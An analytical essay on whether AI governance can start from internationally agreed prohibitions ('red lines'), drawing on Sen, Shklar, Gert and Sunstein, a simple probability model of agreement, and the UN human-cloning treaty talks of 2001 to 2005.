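# Red lines and negative consensus as a route to agreement on AI governance

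## What a red line is and why prohibitions might come first

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies that people use to try to steer how others build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it imposes duties, such as testing a system before release or keeping a person in charge of it. Another approach starts from prohibitions, which campaigners and diplomats usually call red lines. The best-known statement of this approach is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement by the end of 2026, which three research and advocacy groups launched on 22 September 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs one of the three, the French Center for AI Safety, told reporters that nations still divided over their aims for AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (The Verge, *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the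 alarm*).

The division he had in mind was plain a year later at the UN General Assembly. According to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), US President Donald Trump wanted to encourage AI and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and the means to audit them. Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva wanted regulation of the big technology companies, while President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried most about who would share in the benefits. It would be hard to write one programme out of those speeches. Segerie's proposal is to leave such aims unsettled and look for overlap in what the same governments would refuse. (Trump's objection was to international control as such, so it would apply to a shared list of bans as much as to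 a shared standard.)

### Red lines, positive standards and negative consensus

A red line is a prohibition meant to hold regardless of the benefits of crossing it. The campaign's website applies the term to uses and behaviours of AI "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". For example, a ban on social scoring would forbid an authority from rating people on their conduct and treating them better or worse accordingly. An official might defend a scoring scheme under an ordinary regulation by showing that it prevents a lot of fraud, but that defence would fail under a red line because the parties already weighed such benefits when they wrote the ban.

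A positive standard is a rule about what someone must do or achieve, such as a required test, a level of safety, or a design duty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes that any AI system meant for children undergo a child-rights impact assessment before its release. This is a positive standard, so it is a little odd that it appears in a list of red lines.

A prohibition can be worded as a requirement. In remarks that the United Nations published in 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres included among his red lines the demand that "humans must decide" in justice, healthcare and policing, which amounts to a ban on leaving such decisions to machines. A more reliable test than wording is whether a party can comply by leaving something out while carrying on its business. A police force can follow Guterres's rule by not leaving these decisions to machines, but a company that sells AI companions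 for children has to do additional work to carry out an impact assessment.

Negative consensus is agreement on what to rule out, without agreement on what to do instead. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. To do so, they did not have to agree on what AI should do in their armed forces. A red line is a rule, whereas a negative consensus is a shared opinion. Either can exist without the other, since one government can impose a red line on its own territory alone, and many governments can condemn a practice for years without making a rule against it.

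### Kinds of prohibition

A prohibition can apply to a use, a capability or an outcome. A use-based prohibition bans certain uses of an AI system. A capability-based prohibition bans building or releasing a system that can do a certain thing, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. An outcome-based prohibition bans a result, however it comes about.

Campaigners mostly work with a slightly different division, between uses and "behaviours". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), illustrates it with surveillance. Under a ban on the use, someone may own software that could track people in public but may not deploy it for that. A ban on the behaviour shifts the duty from the user to the developer, who has to build the system so that it will not track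 people even when its owner tells it to. A regulator could then find a breach before any surveillance takes place.

Some of the campaign's examples of behaviours are based on capability. One would forbid developing systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorization. A developer would break that rule by building such a system, even if the system never copied itself.

In the same remarks, Guterres proposed a prohibition based on outcomes, saying that AI "must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination". The aspiration is clear, but the sentence doesn't specify who must refrain from what. *AI governance through global red lines* discusses a similar difficulty in defining "power-seeking" by AI systems. One candidate definition is an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. That might include obtaining more computing power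 for a user's harmless task. Self-replication is easier to define because copying is an identifiable event.

The proposed remedy is to mark two boundaries, one where the behaviour is definitely acceptable and one where it is definitely not, and to narrow the grey area between them case by case. Developers would then have to show in advance that their systems will stay on the acceptable side. So prohibiting a behaviour tends to create testing duties, which are positive standards.

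Prohibitions can also be absolute, with no exceptions, or conditional, applying only in stated circumstances. The campaign's phrase "under any circumstances" suggests absolute prohibitions, and its proposed ban on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material is one. Several of its other examples are conditional, such as bans on weapons that kill without meaningful human control and on systems that pass for human without disclosing that they are AI.

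A conditional ban can still be a red line. The condition narrows what the parties forbid, but no party may justify a forbidden act by its benefits. However, applying the condition can require more than a prohibition. States that ban killing without meaningful human control (a disputed standard for how far a person must direct a weapon's use of force) will eventually have to say how much control is enough, which means agreeing on what to require as well as what to forbid.

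### Moratoriums and company thresholds

A moratorium, such as a halt on training more powerful models, suspends a whole line of activity for a fixed period or until some condition holds. A negative consensus covers only particular acts. Pillay (2025), in *The time for AI self-regulation is over*, described the Global Call in those terms, as an attempt to ban or strictly limit the most dangerous behaviours and deployments. Whether to slow AI development is a separate question. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported in November 2026 that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. People on either side could support a ban on AI control of nuclear launch.

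The distinction between a red line and a moratorium is less clear than this suggests. At the campaign's launch, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. *AI governance through global red lines* concedes that developers of systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, probably cannot yet prove that their products will not cross a given red line. If they cannot, a ban that requires such proof is in effect a moratorium on those systems.

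A company's own safety threshold, by contrast, is a measured point, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, at which the company's policy calls for extra safeguards or a halt. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which they would regard severe risks as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". OpenAI's policy, as quoted in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is to stop developing a model that exceeds the company's critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet the company's standard.

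The company sets the level in such a policy, does the measuring and can rewrite the document. No other party has agreed to anything. Definitions also vary between companies, and the campaign wants governments to harmonize and strengthen them. The Verge reported that Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, another of the organizing groups, told reporters that company policies "fall short for real enforcement".

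### How states agree

States that want to turn a shared refusal into a rule have to choose an instrument and a way of adopting it. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a written agreement, whatever its title, that is binding under international law on the states that join it. It describes a declaration as a statement of principles that may carry moral or political force but is generally not binding, and that states do not sign and ratify. AI already has both binding and non-binding instruments. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty. The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, urges states to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance but does not bind them.

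Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, and most others need a simple majority (United Nations, *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*). In practice, the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, which the UN defines as adoption without a vote. A single state can break the consensus by asking for a vote, but the majority can still pass the text. Negotiators work to avoid a vote because most Assembly resolutions are not binding, and states that did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out (United Nations, *How Decisions are Made at the UN*).

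Under a strict consensus rule, one objection blocks the decision. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, describes how this works at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where any of the 166 members can veto. In 2024, 126 members asked to add an investment agreement to the WTO's rules. It would have bound only the members that joined it, but India blocked its addition. Van den Bossche, a former judge on the WTO's appeals body, still sees good reasons for the practice: small states get an equal voice, at least in theory, and members are more likely to comply with what they have accepted.

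At the WTO, the phrase "negative consensus" also has an established legal meaning, unrelated to the one defined above. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block the ruling, as *Introduction: Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed this rule, so members set up a dispute panel or adopt its report unless there is a consensus against doing so. Blocking a report therefore requires every member present to go along, including the country that won the case, which will hardly ever do so.

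Even at the WTO, negative consensus has weakened. A losing country can appeal, and members may not adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. But appeals never end, because the United States has for years blocked the appointment of appeal judges. *WTO: South declares consensus rule "non-negotiable"* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Colombia told other members the system had in practice gone back to positive consensus. At the WTO, the term refers to a voting procedure, which could be used to adopt any decision. In AI governance, "negative consensus" refers to the content of an agreement, which states could reach by treaty, declaration or majority vote.

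### The argument in six premises

Stated in full, the case for negotiating prohibitions before positive standards has six premises.

1. Parties who disagree about what is good still share some judgements of what is bad. The Global Call for AI Red Lines calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" among states, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that would spread across their borders. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, made a related case for a "negative list" of AI applications. Experts had no coherent positive vision to offer, it argued, and people resist a loss harder than they pursue an equal gain, so firm public opposition is a better guide for lawmakers than lukewarm approval. Its example was the retailer Target, whose software correctly inferred that a teenage customer was pregnant, to the surprise of her family. Target had broken no law, but it changed its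 approach.

2. They can adopt a ban without sharing their reasons for it. One government may want to outlaw AI that poses as a human being because of fraud, another because it regards the deception as an insult to the person deceived. Both can sign the same clause.

3. Uncertainty pushes them towards the same bans. A government that cannot tell whether it or a rival will first have a system able to design pathogens has a reason to want nobody to have one. Policy Options applied a version of the thought to public opinion: views of a new technology swing about, but strong disapproval is more predictable than nuanced approval.

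4. A simple ban is easier to keep than a graded limit. A graded limit allows an activity up to some measured amount, so the parties must agree on the measure and on the number, and can then argue about whether someone is slightly over. A ban on all AI control of nuclear launch needs no number, and one clear instance is a breach.

5. Commercial interests do not undo the agreement. Companies lose whatever they would have earned from the thing banned, and they may lobby against the ban, press for loose definitions or move to a more permissive country. The premise is that they will not do so to the point of defeating it. Russell's contribution at the launch was to deny that much of value is at stake: countries can have AI for medical diagnosis and economic development, he said, without AGI that nobody knows how to control.

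6. The first agreement makes later ones easier. *AI governance through global red lines* presents red lines as groundwork for shared technical standards, incident reporting and plans for emergencies. Policy Options expected something narrower, a gradually lengthening list of "don'ts", which would mean more prohibitions and not necessarily any positive standards. The "first" in "prohibitions first" depends on this premise. A ban might be worth having for the harm it prevents even if nothing followed from it, but states would then have no special reason to negotiate it ahead of everything else.

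## Whether people who disagree about the good agree about the bad

The argument for starting negotiations with prohibitions rests on the claim that people who disagree about what is good still agree about some of what is bad. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave this claim its most developed defence, in an argument about justice rather than technology. His main target was the philosopher John Rawls, who had asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls expected them all to choose the same principles. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) doubted that they would and argued that they did not need to.

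### Condemning slavery without a shared ideal

Sen illustrates his doubt with three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne wants it because only she can play it, Bob because he is poor and has no other toys, and Carla because she made it. Each child appeals to a principle that an impartial judge could accept. Sen thinks reasoning may never establish which principle should take priority, in which case people will not agree on what a perfectly just distribution is. Although Sen does not make this point, all three principles count against breaking the flute.

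People's rankings can therefore have gaps. *The Idea of Justice* traces the gaps to missing information, to considerations that conflict even when the facts are known, and to differences between people's rankings. The comparisons everyone shares make up the "intersection" of their rankings. If you rank x above y above z, and I rank y above x above z, we disagree about which is best but agree that z is worst.

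In a later lecture, *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) worked out what someone can do with an incomplete ranking. In his example, Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after thinking it through as far as he can, Ashraf may be unable to judge either outcome better, or the two equally bad. He can still be certain that both are better than destroying the whole of Iraq. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Neither of Ashraf's two options is optimal but both are maximal, so he can reasonably choose either and reject the third. Negotiators who reject the options they all think worse are doing much the same thing, and they don't need to agree on which remaining option is best.

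Sen's historical example is slavery, which Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger role in the society that followed than Wollstonecraft would have. People can likewise condemn a preventable famine while disagreeing about income tax, inheritance and copyright.

These two examples differ, though. A slaveholder can comply with abolition by letting people go, but ending a famine takes more than refraining from something, because someone has to find the food and pay for it. In *Unlocatable Justice*, a review of Sen's book, Bénicourt (2010) pointed out that people who agree that such things are unjust may not agree on how to combat them. Several items on Sen's list of shared condemnations, including illiteracy and epidemics, are like famine in this respect. People who condemn them agree about bad outcomes, which is more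 common than agreement about forbidden acts.

People can also agree on comparisons without agreeing on a boundary. Two governments, for example, might agree that less surveillance is better than more without agreeing on any level that is intolerable. Estlund (2016) notes that calling slavery unjust already entails a partition, meaning a line between the just and the unjust. A red line requires a partition too.

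### Cruelty, fear and common moral rules

The political theorist Judith Shklar started from the bad more deliberately than Sen did. She proposed a greatest evil for politics to avoid, rather than a highest good for it to pursue, and described that evil as "cruelty and the fear it inspires, and the very fear of fear itself" (quoted in Kaufmann, *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*). *Putting Cruelty First* (Shklar, 1982) defines cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear. Shklar followed the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, who found that cruelty revolted him at once and that this revulsion did more to make him merciful than any example of mercy. If most people are like Montaigne, they can share this revulsion without agreeing on a theory of the good.

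Shklar did not assume that everyone who hates cruelty gives it the same importance. Her essay opens with a Catholic friend, a gentle man and a defender of political freedom, who asked irritably why liberals had to bring everything down to cruelty. He hated cruelty as much as she did, but for a believer the worst sin is pride, the rejection of God, so cruelty cannot come first. Shklar concluded that most people may agree about right and wrong and still differ enormously in how they rank the virtues and vices. This is a problem for premise 1, because a red line is partly a claim about rank, namely that the forbidden thing is bad enough to outweigh any benefit it might bring. Two governments may both dislike mass surveillance, but one of them will refuse to sign a ban if it fears terrorism more.

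The Spanish conquerors of the Americas professed a religion of charity but slaughtered the people they found there. Montesquieu, whom Shklar quotes, explained with heavy irony that they could not suppose their victims to be human, because then they might have had to doubt that they themselves were Christians. The conquerors kept their rule against cruelty but decided that it did not cover these victims. A government that has signed a ban on an AI system can likewise decide that its own system is not the kind that the ban covers.

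Bernard Gert, an American moral philosopher, argued that ordinary morality consists largely of prohibitions. His book *Common Morality* (2004) lists ten rules. Five forbid causing a particular harm: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom or loss of pleasure. The other five tell people not to deceive, to keep their promises, not to cheat, to obey the law and to do their duty. Gert explained the emphasis on prohibitions by arguing that a person can obey them towards everyone all the time. Nobody can relieve everyone's pain all the time, so he classed helping people as a moral ideal, which morality encourages but does not generally require.

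This gives premise 1 a plausible foundation, because nearly everyone wants to avoid death and pain, whatever else they want. But Gert also held that rational people rank these harms differently, and he allowed justified exceptions to every rule. So his account supports a shared list of wrongs better than it supports prohibitions that hold regardless of the benefits.

### A model of overlapping rejections

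Suppose several governments are discussing five options for police use of facial recognition: no use at all, searches with a court warrant, searches after any arrest, live scanning at large events, and continuous tracking of everyone in public. Each government has a favourite and a set of options it finds unacceptable. Negative consensus consists of the options that every government finds unacceptable.

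| Government | Favourite | Unacceptable options |
|---|---|---|
| A | No use | Searches after any arrest, live scanning, continuous tracking |
| B | Searches after any arrest | No use, continuous tracking |
| C | Live scanning at events | No use, searches only with a warrant, continuous tracking |
| D | Continuous tracking | No use, searches only with a warrant |

Governments A, B and C each favour a different option, and they cannot compromise because each of the five options is unacceptable to at least one of them. But all three reject continuous tracking, so they can ban it and still follow their own policies on everything else.

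That last step works because police rules can differ from country to country. If the three had to run one police force together, a ban on tracking would leave them with four options and no way to choose between them. Negative consensus is most useful where each party can choose its own policy once they have all excluded the worst.

The overlap becomes empty if government D joins, which exports tracking systems and uses them at home to keep its rulers in office. D shares some rejections with B and C, but no option is unacceptable to all four. A new party can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged, so the size of the group matters a good deal. A, B and C could still keep the ban among themselves, which would protect their residents from their own police but not from a foreign government that buys D's systems.

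Bénicourt made a similar point using Sen's own account of intersecting rankings. Agreement extends only as far as people's views overlap, so if those views diverge, nothing guarantees that people will agree about famine or genocide any more than about tax. Sen's argument shows that people can agree on wrongs without agreeing on ideals, but not how much they do agree.

### The arithmetic of agreement

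Suppose that two parties judge independently and that each rejects a given option with probability 0.9. Both reject it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For comparison, if each party also has one favourite among five options, and each option is equally likely to be the favourite, they share a favourite with probability 0.2, because the second party has a one-in-five chance of favouring whatever the first does.

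The gap widens in larger groups. The probability that ten parties all reject the option is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the probability that they all share a favourite is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. But unanimous rejection also becomes less likely as the group grows. For the 193 member states of the United Nations, its probability is 0.9¹⁹³, which is between one and two in a billion. If the states judge independently, each would have to reject the option with a probability of about 0.996 to give an even chance of unanimity.

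States do sometimes agree in such numbers, as UNESCO's members did on a text against social scoring, and independent judgement cannot explain it. Their judgements must be correlated, meaning that whatever leads one state to reject a practice tends to lead the others to reject it too. Suppose a practice's danger has a 0.8 probability of being plain to everyone, in which case all states reject the practice, and a 0.2 probability of being obscure, in which case each state independently rejects it with probability 0.5. Each state still rejects the practice with probability 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, as before, but the probability that all 193 reject it is now about 0.8.

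Premise 1 therefore depends on a common cause of rejection, and strong disapproval in each state is not enough. Gert's basic harms could be such a cause, since people everywhere are vulnerable to them. Shared evidence of a danger could be another. Correlated interests can also make agreement harder. If several states earn money from tracking systems, they will tend to hold out together.

The voting rule also matters. If each of the 193 states independently has a 0.9 probability of rejecting the option, about 174 will reject it on average. Unanimity is then almost impossible, but a two-thirds majority, which needs only 129 states if everyone votes, is almost certain. Such a majority may not be enough, depending on which states dissent. A declaration against AI-designed pathogens loses much of its value if the few states able to make them vote against it.

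### Whether shared condemnation needs a theory

Sen's critics have mostly accepted his examples but denied that they generalize. In *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, Boot (2011) argued that a comparison always needs a criterion. Sen had said that people can compare two smaller mountains without knowing about Mount Everest. Boot agreed, but replied that they do need to know they are comparing heights. If the criterion were difficulty of climbing, K2 might rank first instead of Everest. Justice has several criteria, and people weigh them differently. In Boot's view, the theories that Sen wanted to do without are needed to determine which criteria count and by how much.

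Boot illustrated the difficulty with three parties who rank need, utility and liberty. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers liberty, then need, then utility, and the third prefers utility, then liberty, then need. A majority therefore ranks need above utility, utility above liberty, and liberty above need, so no criterion comes first.

Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, gave cases where lacking an ideal of justice causes practical problems. If one welfare state has more working poor and another has more unemployed people, nobody can say which is less just without deciding whether poverty or unemployment is worse. In other cases, people deny that there is any injustice. Many citizens of liberal societies believe that women and men already have equal standing, and a critic has to spell out what equality would require to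 show that they are wrong. Similarly, when a government denies that its cameras amount to mass surveillance, its critics will need an account of acceptable surveillance, which an appeal to shared revulsion won't provide.

Her remaining argument concerns the order of reforms. She imagined a society that scores 50 out of 100 for justice. One reform would raise the score to 70 and another only to 55, but the first could lead to 80 at best, while the second could eventually lead to 95. Without some idea of the goal, reformers will choose the first for its larger immediate gain and get stuck at 80 or below. A quick ban on the most repugnant use of a technology could go wrong in this way if it used up the political will for something better.

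Both critics conceded the flagrant cases. Boot wrote that some injustices are injustices on any reasonable theory, and Robeyns listed child soldiers and sex slavery among the wrongs that can be identified without an ideal theory. These concessions are enough for premise 1, which claims only that parties share *some* judgements of what is bad. But because they cover only flagrant cases, they limit what the premise can be used for. A ban on AI-generated child abuse material probably targets a flagrant case, but a ban on predicting who will commit a crime may not, and for bans of the second kind the critics' demand for criteria seems right.

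### The benefit that a ban gives up

People who disagree about the good may also disagree about what a ban would sacrifice. The political philosopher Michael Walzer developed this idea in *On Negative Politics*, a reply to Shklar. He observed that people who build a bulwark against tyranny are rarely defending just their physical survival. They are also defending families, property, religions and customary ways of life, which differ from place to place even when the threat is the same.

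An apparent consensus against mass surveillance can fail because one government sees it as a threat to private life and another as protection for public order. The two may still agree about the harm. Suppose both put the harm at 10 on some common scale, but the first expects benefits of 4 from safer streets and the second expects 14. The first rejects surveillance and the second doesn't, although each would sincerely say that it deplores intrusion into people's lives.

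Walzer still saw a use for negative politics. He thought people should often support the defence of societies whose arrangements they dislike, if the alternative is terror, because they have learned to fear terror more than hierarchy. The equivalent for AI would be a practice so harmful that no party could plausibly think its benefits came close to the harm, or one that nobody's idea of a good society calls for. Leaving a nuclear launch decision to a machine may qualify, since one error could destroy any country, even if governments disagree about nearly everything else. Surveillance doesn't qualify, because some governments see it as part of the good they are pursuing.

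### Whether a ban is only a duty reworded

A more technical objection is that prohibitions and positive duties differ only in wording. For example, "do not release an untested model" means the same as "test a model before releasing it". If any prohibition can be reworded as a duty, people who agree on prohibitions also agree on the equivalent duties, so prohibitions are no easier to agree on.

One test of a genuine prohibition is whether a party can comply by not doing something while still carrying on its business. The rule against releasing untested models fails this test, because a company that complied by releasing nothing would have no product. Gert's point about impartiality also applies, since a party can observe any number of genuine prohibitions at once, while positive duties compete for the same time and money.

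The model of the five policing options suggests a better answer, which does not depend on wording. A ban on continuous tracking rules out one option, while a requirement that police use warrants and nothing else rules out four. Requiring something specific therefore amounts to banning every alternative, and the parties must agree on each of those bans. If two parties independently reject each unwanted option with probability 0.9, they agree on a single ban with probability 0.81 but on all four with probability of only about 0.43. For ten parties, the figures are about 0.35 and 0.015.

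This also removes a possible bias from the earlier comparison, which set a yes-or-no question about a bad option against a choice among five favourites. Here every judgement is a rejection with the same probability, and the narrow rule is still easier to agree on, because it is narrow. A prohibition such as "never release a system unless you have proved it safe" is negative in form but excludes most of what AI companies currently do, so it should be about as hard to agree on as an ambitious positive standard. A modest positive standard that excludes very little, such as a duty to label AI-generated video, might well be easier.

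### Evidence on wrongs and ideals

*Proscriptive Versus Prescriptive Morality* (Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp, 2009) reports seven studies of how people think about prohibitions and positive duties. Participants saw prohibitions as concrete and mandatory, and positive duties as more abstract and more a matter of choice. They blamed people more for breaking a prohibition than for failing to do good, and gave more credit for doing good than for obeying a prohibition.

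These results help to explain why a ban feels firmer than an aspiration, but they are less informative about whether people agree. Two people can each regard their own prohibitions as strict and concrete and still hold quite different ones, as with the dietary laws of different religions.

Anthropological evidence suggests that people agree widely about goods as well as wrongs, at least when the goods are described in general terms. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and dividing disputed resources fairly. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. People still disagree about priorities, such as how much a person owes to relatives when strangers need help more. Sen observed that people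 can likewise care about both economic equality and personal liberty but give them different weights.

This suggests that premise 1 slightly misplaces the contrast between good and bad. People share a rough list of goods and a rough list of evils, but disagree about how to rank the items on each. A narrow prohibition is easier to agree on when almost nobody wants the forbidden thing for its own sake and few have much to gain from it, because the parties then have little to rank. Once the thing has serious uses, they have to weigh it against other goods, and their disagreement about ranking returns.

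Opinion on autonomous weapons looks like a case of this. In a 28-country Ipsos survey published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 21 per cent supported it. That margin is large for a question of military policy, but 61 per cent is still far below the 0.9 in the arithmetic above. Respondents also answered as individuals, without a defence ministry's view of what an adversary might deploy. Among the opponents, about two-thirds said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half objected that nobody would be accountable for what they did.

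## Agreeing on a ban without agreeing on the reasons or the details

The opponents of autonomous weapons in the Ipsos survey gave different reasons, but they could all have voted for the same ban. Premise 2 of the case for starting with prohibitions is that governments can also agree on a ban for different reasons. The theory behind this premise comes from the study of how judges reach decisions.

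### Leaving out the reasons or the details

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) considered how judges on the same court can decide many cases together, and quickly, even when they disagree about liberty, equality or the purpose of punishment. He observed that they usually agree on who wins and on a narrow rule to explain it, and leave their deeper convictions out of the judgment. He called the result an incompletely theorized agreement. Lawmakers reach such agreements too. Three of them can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one because he believes people have duties to nature, another because she wants stable ecosystems, and a third because he hopes some obscure species will yield a medicine.

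Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the evidence to work out which sentences would do so. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average of past sentences. This let the commissioners agree on guidelines, though not necessarily good ones. Sunstein conceded that using past averages may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges.

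An agreement can also be incomplete in the opposite way, when people accept a general formula and leave open what it requires. In Sunstein's example, people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. American legislators have often managed to set up a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Officials who had no part in the agreement then had to decide what those terms required.

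Both kinds of agreement leave some questions for later. Governments that agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it have settled what to do now, but they may disagree about the next case. For example, two governments might ban AI from posing as a human, one because it enables fraud and the other because it insults the people it deceives. A chatbot that comforts lonely people by posing as a human volunteer defrauds nobody, so the first government might permit it, while the second would have to ban it.

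Governments that agree on a formula leave more for later, because they have not yet decided what anyone must stop doing. But they can bring in more signatories, including some who would have refused any particular application of the formula.

Rawls had looked for abstract principles that people with different beliefs could share, whereas Sunstein thought that people who disagree about principles can often agree on the outcome of a particular case. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) described how judges who get stuck on an abstraction move to something more specific. This approach also means that losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because a litigant whose theory of equality the court has not ruled on can hope to win with it in a later case.

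A court has to decide the case before it, and its decision binds the losers, but a government that dislikes a proposed ban can refuse to sign it or hold out for a different one.

The method also works for positive standards, such as the rules for paying disability benefits, which are one of Sunstein's examples. People can apply these rules without sharing a theory of what disabled people deserve. If premise 2 is true, then, it makes positive standards easier to agree on too, and governments need some other reason to negotiate prohibitions first.

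### The idea applied to AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed incompletely theorized agreements as a truce within their own field, AI governance. Some of their colleagues worked on harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, and others on the dangers of much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups and ignore it.

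Stix and Maas cite a precedent from the 1950s and 1960s, when a network of scientists opposed to anti-ballistic missile systems kept a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals and built links to Soviet scientists. In their account, this helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

The proposal sets two conditions for using the method: the underlying dispute must look impossible to settle soon, and the practical problem must be urgent. One candidate for agreement was caution about publishing AI research that criminals or others could misuse. A researcher worried about disinformation and one worried about the open development of very advanced AI could both support it. The other candidates were rules for military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities shape people's behaviour without their knowledge. On the last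 of these, one camp had commercial surveillance in mind, while the other feared that some future generation would use such tools to fix its own values permanently.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement of this kind may be brittle, since nobody has worked out its limits and new developments in AI could suddenly put the parties on opposite sides. It is also a stopgap. Two camps that settle early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them both to prefer another.

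The drawback most relevant to red lines is vagueness. Stix and Maas counted a certification scheme with specified safety tests as a policy, but not the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They thought a vague agreement could be worse than none, because the parties would stop airing their disagreements without having agreed on a policy.

This was a proposal, and it concerned scholars, who give up little by signing a joint recommendation. The proposal's model of a well-made agreement, the certification scheme, is also a positive standard rather than a ban. A better test is a case where states wanted the same prohibition for different reasons and tried to write it into a treaty.

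### The cloning talks

In 2001, France and Germany proposed that the UN negotiate a binding treaty on human cloning. Human cloning begins with an embryo that carries the genes of a living person. In reproductive cloning, the embryo would develop into a baby. In research cloning, which its supporters call therapeutic, scientists take cells from the embryo to study or treat disease, which destroys the embryo.

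*The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, explains why France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning at once and leave research cloning for later. They knew that a ban on both would not get a consensus, and they expected the narrow treaty to set a precedent for harder questions in genetics, which is an example of premise 6. Both countries had already banned research cloning at home, so nobody could accuse them of wanting to protect it.

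The United States refused, and in 2002 it and 35 other countries backed a treaty against both kinds of cloning. One American bioethicist compared the politics to "a game of chicken" (Los Angeles Times, 2002). By autumn the group was large enough to block a consensus.

A year later, two rival drafts were circulating. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a chronology of the talks, lists 45 states as sponsors of the wide ban, including Costa Rica and the United States, and 14 as sponsors of the narrow one, including Belgium, Brazil, China, Japan and the United Kingdom. Neither draft came to a vote, because Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate until 2005, and the motion passed by one vote. But the General Assembly then put the subject back on its agenda for 2004.

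| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Postpone the debate to 2005 (legal committee) | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| February 2005 | Recommend a declaration (legal committee) | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 2005 | Adopt the declaration (General Assembly) | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The draft Belgium presented in October 2004 would have banned reproductive cloning without exception and let each state choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Belgium argued that its draft covered what the delegations agreed on. It also argued that the states doing the research, the ones whose participation mattered, would never join a treaty on Costa Rica's terms. The British delegate said that if the UN set out to ban both kinds of cloning, the United Kingdom would neither take part in the negotiations nor sign the resulting treaty (United Nations, 2004).

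As a concession, China dropped its objection to including rules on research cloning in the same treaty. Singapore's delegate complained that an "all-or-nothing attitude" had kept three years of talks from producing any result, although everyone agreed on the urgent part.

In November 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Text Calls for Further Discussions on Human Cloning* reports that the committee avoided a divisive vote by agreeing to work on a declaration instead, based on a text Italy introduced.

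### How a dispute over scope blocked the shared part

Delegates' positions suggest that the two camps ranked the possible results differently. States in the wide-ban camp preferred a ban on both kinds of cloning, then no treaty, then a ban on reproductive cloning alone. States that conducted cloning research or wanted to allow it preferred a ban on reproductive cloning alone, then no treaty, then a ban on both. Having no treaty was therefore the second choice of both camps and the only result that neither had a reason to block.

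Governments that abhorred all cloning preferred no ban to a partial one as a matter of principle. The American delegate said that a partial ban would "essentially authorize" the creation of a human embryo in order to destroy it, according to the United Nations' *Ethical issues stressed as Legal Committee continues debate on two draft texts* (2004). A United Nations record of the 2002 debate notes that opponents of a partial ban already feared it would send the wrong signal. On this view, the treaty's silence about research would amount to approval. A law that allowed scientists to create cloned embryos but not to let them become babies would even require somebody to destroy them.

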